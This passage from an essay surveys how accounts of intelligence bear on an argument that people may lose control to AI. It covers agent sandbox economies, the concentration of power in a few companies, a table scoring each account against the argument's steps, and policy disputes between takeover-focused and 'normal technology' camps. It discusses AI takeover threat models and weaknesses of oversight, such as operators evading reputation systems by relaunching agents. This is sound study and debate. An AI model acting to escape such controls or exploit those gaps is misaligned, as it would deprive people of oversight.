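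Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose governing such groups through sandbox economies, markets where agents trade under strict rules, with audits, reputation records and human oversight. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these economies by whether somebody designed them or they arose on their own, and by how freely they can exchange things with the outside world. A high-risk industry might have to test its agents in a sealed sandbox first. Current trends lead towards an open sandbox that nobody designed, which would hardly differ from agents doing business in the ordinary economy.

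The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Teams of agents have outperformed single agents when their members had different information or could divide the work, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The differences between agents may therefore come mainly from their tools and permissions. If so, limiting which permissions agents can combine might do more good than testing more models.

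A sealed sandbox is safe, but its agents can't do useful work outside it, and every opening that makes it more useful also makes it less safe. Reputation works among people because they can't easily change identity, but an operator can delete a distrusted agent and start another under a new name. The market rules would therefore have to tie each agent to a person or company that pays for any damage it causes. Even a well-run market of agents that meets Tomašev's standard could fail Kulveit's, because it might no longer need people.

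### Control by a few companies

People can also lose control to other people. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence is social, and that the usual vision of AI rests on the mistaken idea that a machine has it by itself. It adds that this vision tends to concentrate power, resources and decision-making in an engineering elite. The economist Glen Weyl, a co-author, has since argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people and the natural world. He thinks that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025).

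Calling nature and society a superintelligence makes the word less useful for discussing risk, because it no longer refers only to the machines people worry about. But Siddarth and colleagues' concern doesn't depend on that definition. Anyone who wanted to run a large company or a state used to need thousands of people who knew how things worked and could refuse to help. A model that combines much of their knowledge makes each of them easier to replace, and whoever controls the model gains the power they lose. Kulveit's point about soldiers also supports this, since an obedient automated army is as useful to a dictator as it would be to an AI.

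Few companies can afford to train the best models, whatever their managers believe about minds, so a mistaken idea of intelligence is probably not the main cause of concentrated AI power. But such beliefs can make the concentration worse. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. A government that accepted this story might give those leaders even more power.

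Competition between companies limits what any one owner can demand, as do the models that some developers publish for anyone to run. But both also make the same abilities available to more people who might misuse them, so a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other.

### The accounts against the steps

In the table, "strengthened" means that an account gives more reason to accept a step than the individual-mind picture does, and "weakened" means that it gives less. The marks reflect the evidence up to late 2026. The last column gives the overall effect on the conclusion that people may lose control.

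| Account | 1. Ability | 2. Power | 3. Speed | 4. Goals | 5. Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking with tools and other people | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Intelligence as fit with an environment | Unchanged | Weakened | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Situated knowledge | Unchanged | Weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened | Strengthened |
| Cumulative culture, applied to one AI | Unchanged | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged | Weakened |
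| Cumulative culture, applied to many AIs that share what they learn | Unchanged | Strengthened | Strengthened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
| Civilisation as the thing that improves AI | Unchanged | Unchanged | Weakened | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Models as cultural and social technologies | Unchanged | Strengthened | Unchanged | Weakened | Unchanged |
| Groups of AI agents | Strengthened | Strengthened | Unchanged | Strengthened | Strengthened |
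| AI as normal technology | Unchanged | Weakened | Weakened | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unchanged | Strengthened | Unchanged | Strengthened | Strengthened |

Cumulative culture has two rows because the theory implies both that one isolated AI would be weak and that a large population of AIs could be very strong. Situated knowledge strengthens step 4 by drawing attention to whose goals an AI serves. Gradual disempowerment changes what that step means, because the goals that drift from ours belong to companies and governments as much as to machines.

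### Policies on which the sides differ

The sharpest disagreement is over who should have access to powerful models. *AI as Normal Technology* opposes keeping them in a few hands, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the AI. In their 2026 restatement, Kapoor and colleagues call this the most neglected part of managing AI risk. People who fear a takeover put more weight on slowing the most capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But a society that waits to respond until AI is in wide use could be too late if the danger begins in a laboratory.

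The sides also differ over what developers should build. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, complain that too much research aims to replace workers rather than make teams of people and AI more capable. Siddarth and colleagues likewise want AI that adds to human cooperation. Such tools would slow the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but only while mixed teams outperformed AI alone. After that, governments would have to decide whether to protect human roles that cost more than machines.

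Governments could start with taxes and labour law. Employers pay social contributions and minimum wages for people but face few equivalent costs for AI systems, so the rules encourage them to automate.

Paying everyone an income from the profits of AI is a popular proposal for replacing lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. An alternative would be to give people shares in the companies that own the AI, which a government would find harder to take away than a monthly payment. But a state can seize shares too, so either plan would depend on courts and elections still working.

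For groups of agents, the choice is between making each agent safe and governing how agents deal with one another. Tomašev and colleagues want to go beyond making each agent safe, as do James Evans and colleagues with institutional alignment. Farrell and Shalizi's work on bureaucracy is a reason for caution about such governance, because rules that look neutral can favour whoever understands them best.

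It is easier to agree on what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Kapoor and colleagues want regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on where they agreed. If wages fell while output rose, or agents' research papers began to pass expert review, both sides would have reason to change their policies.
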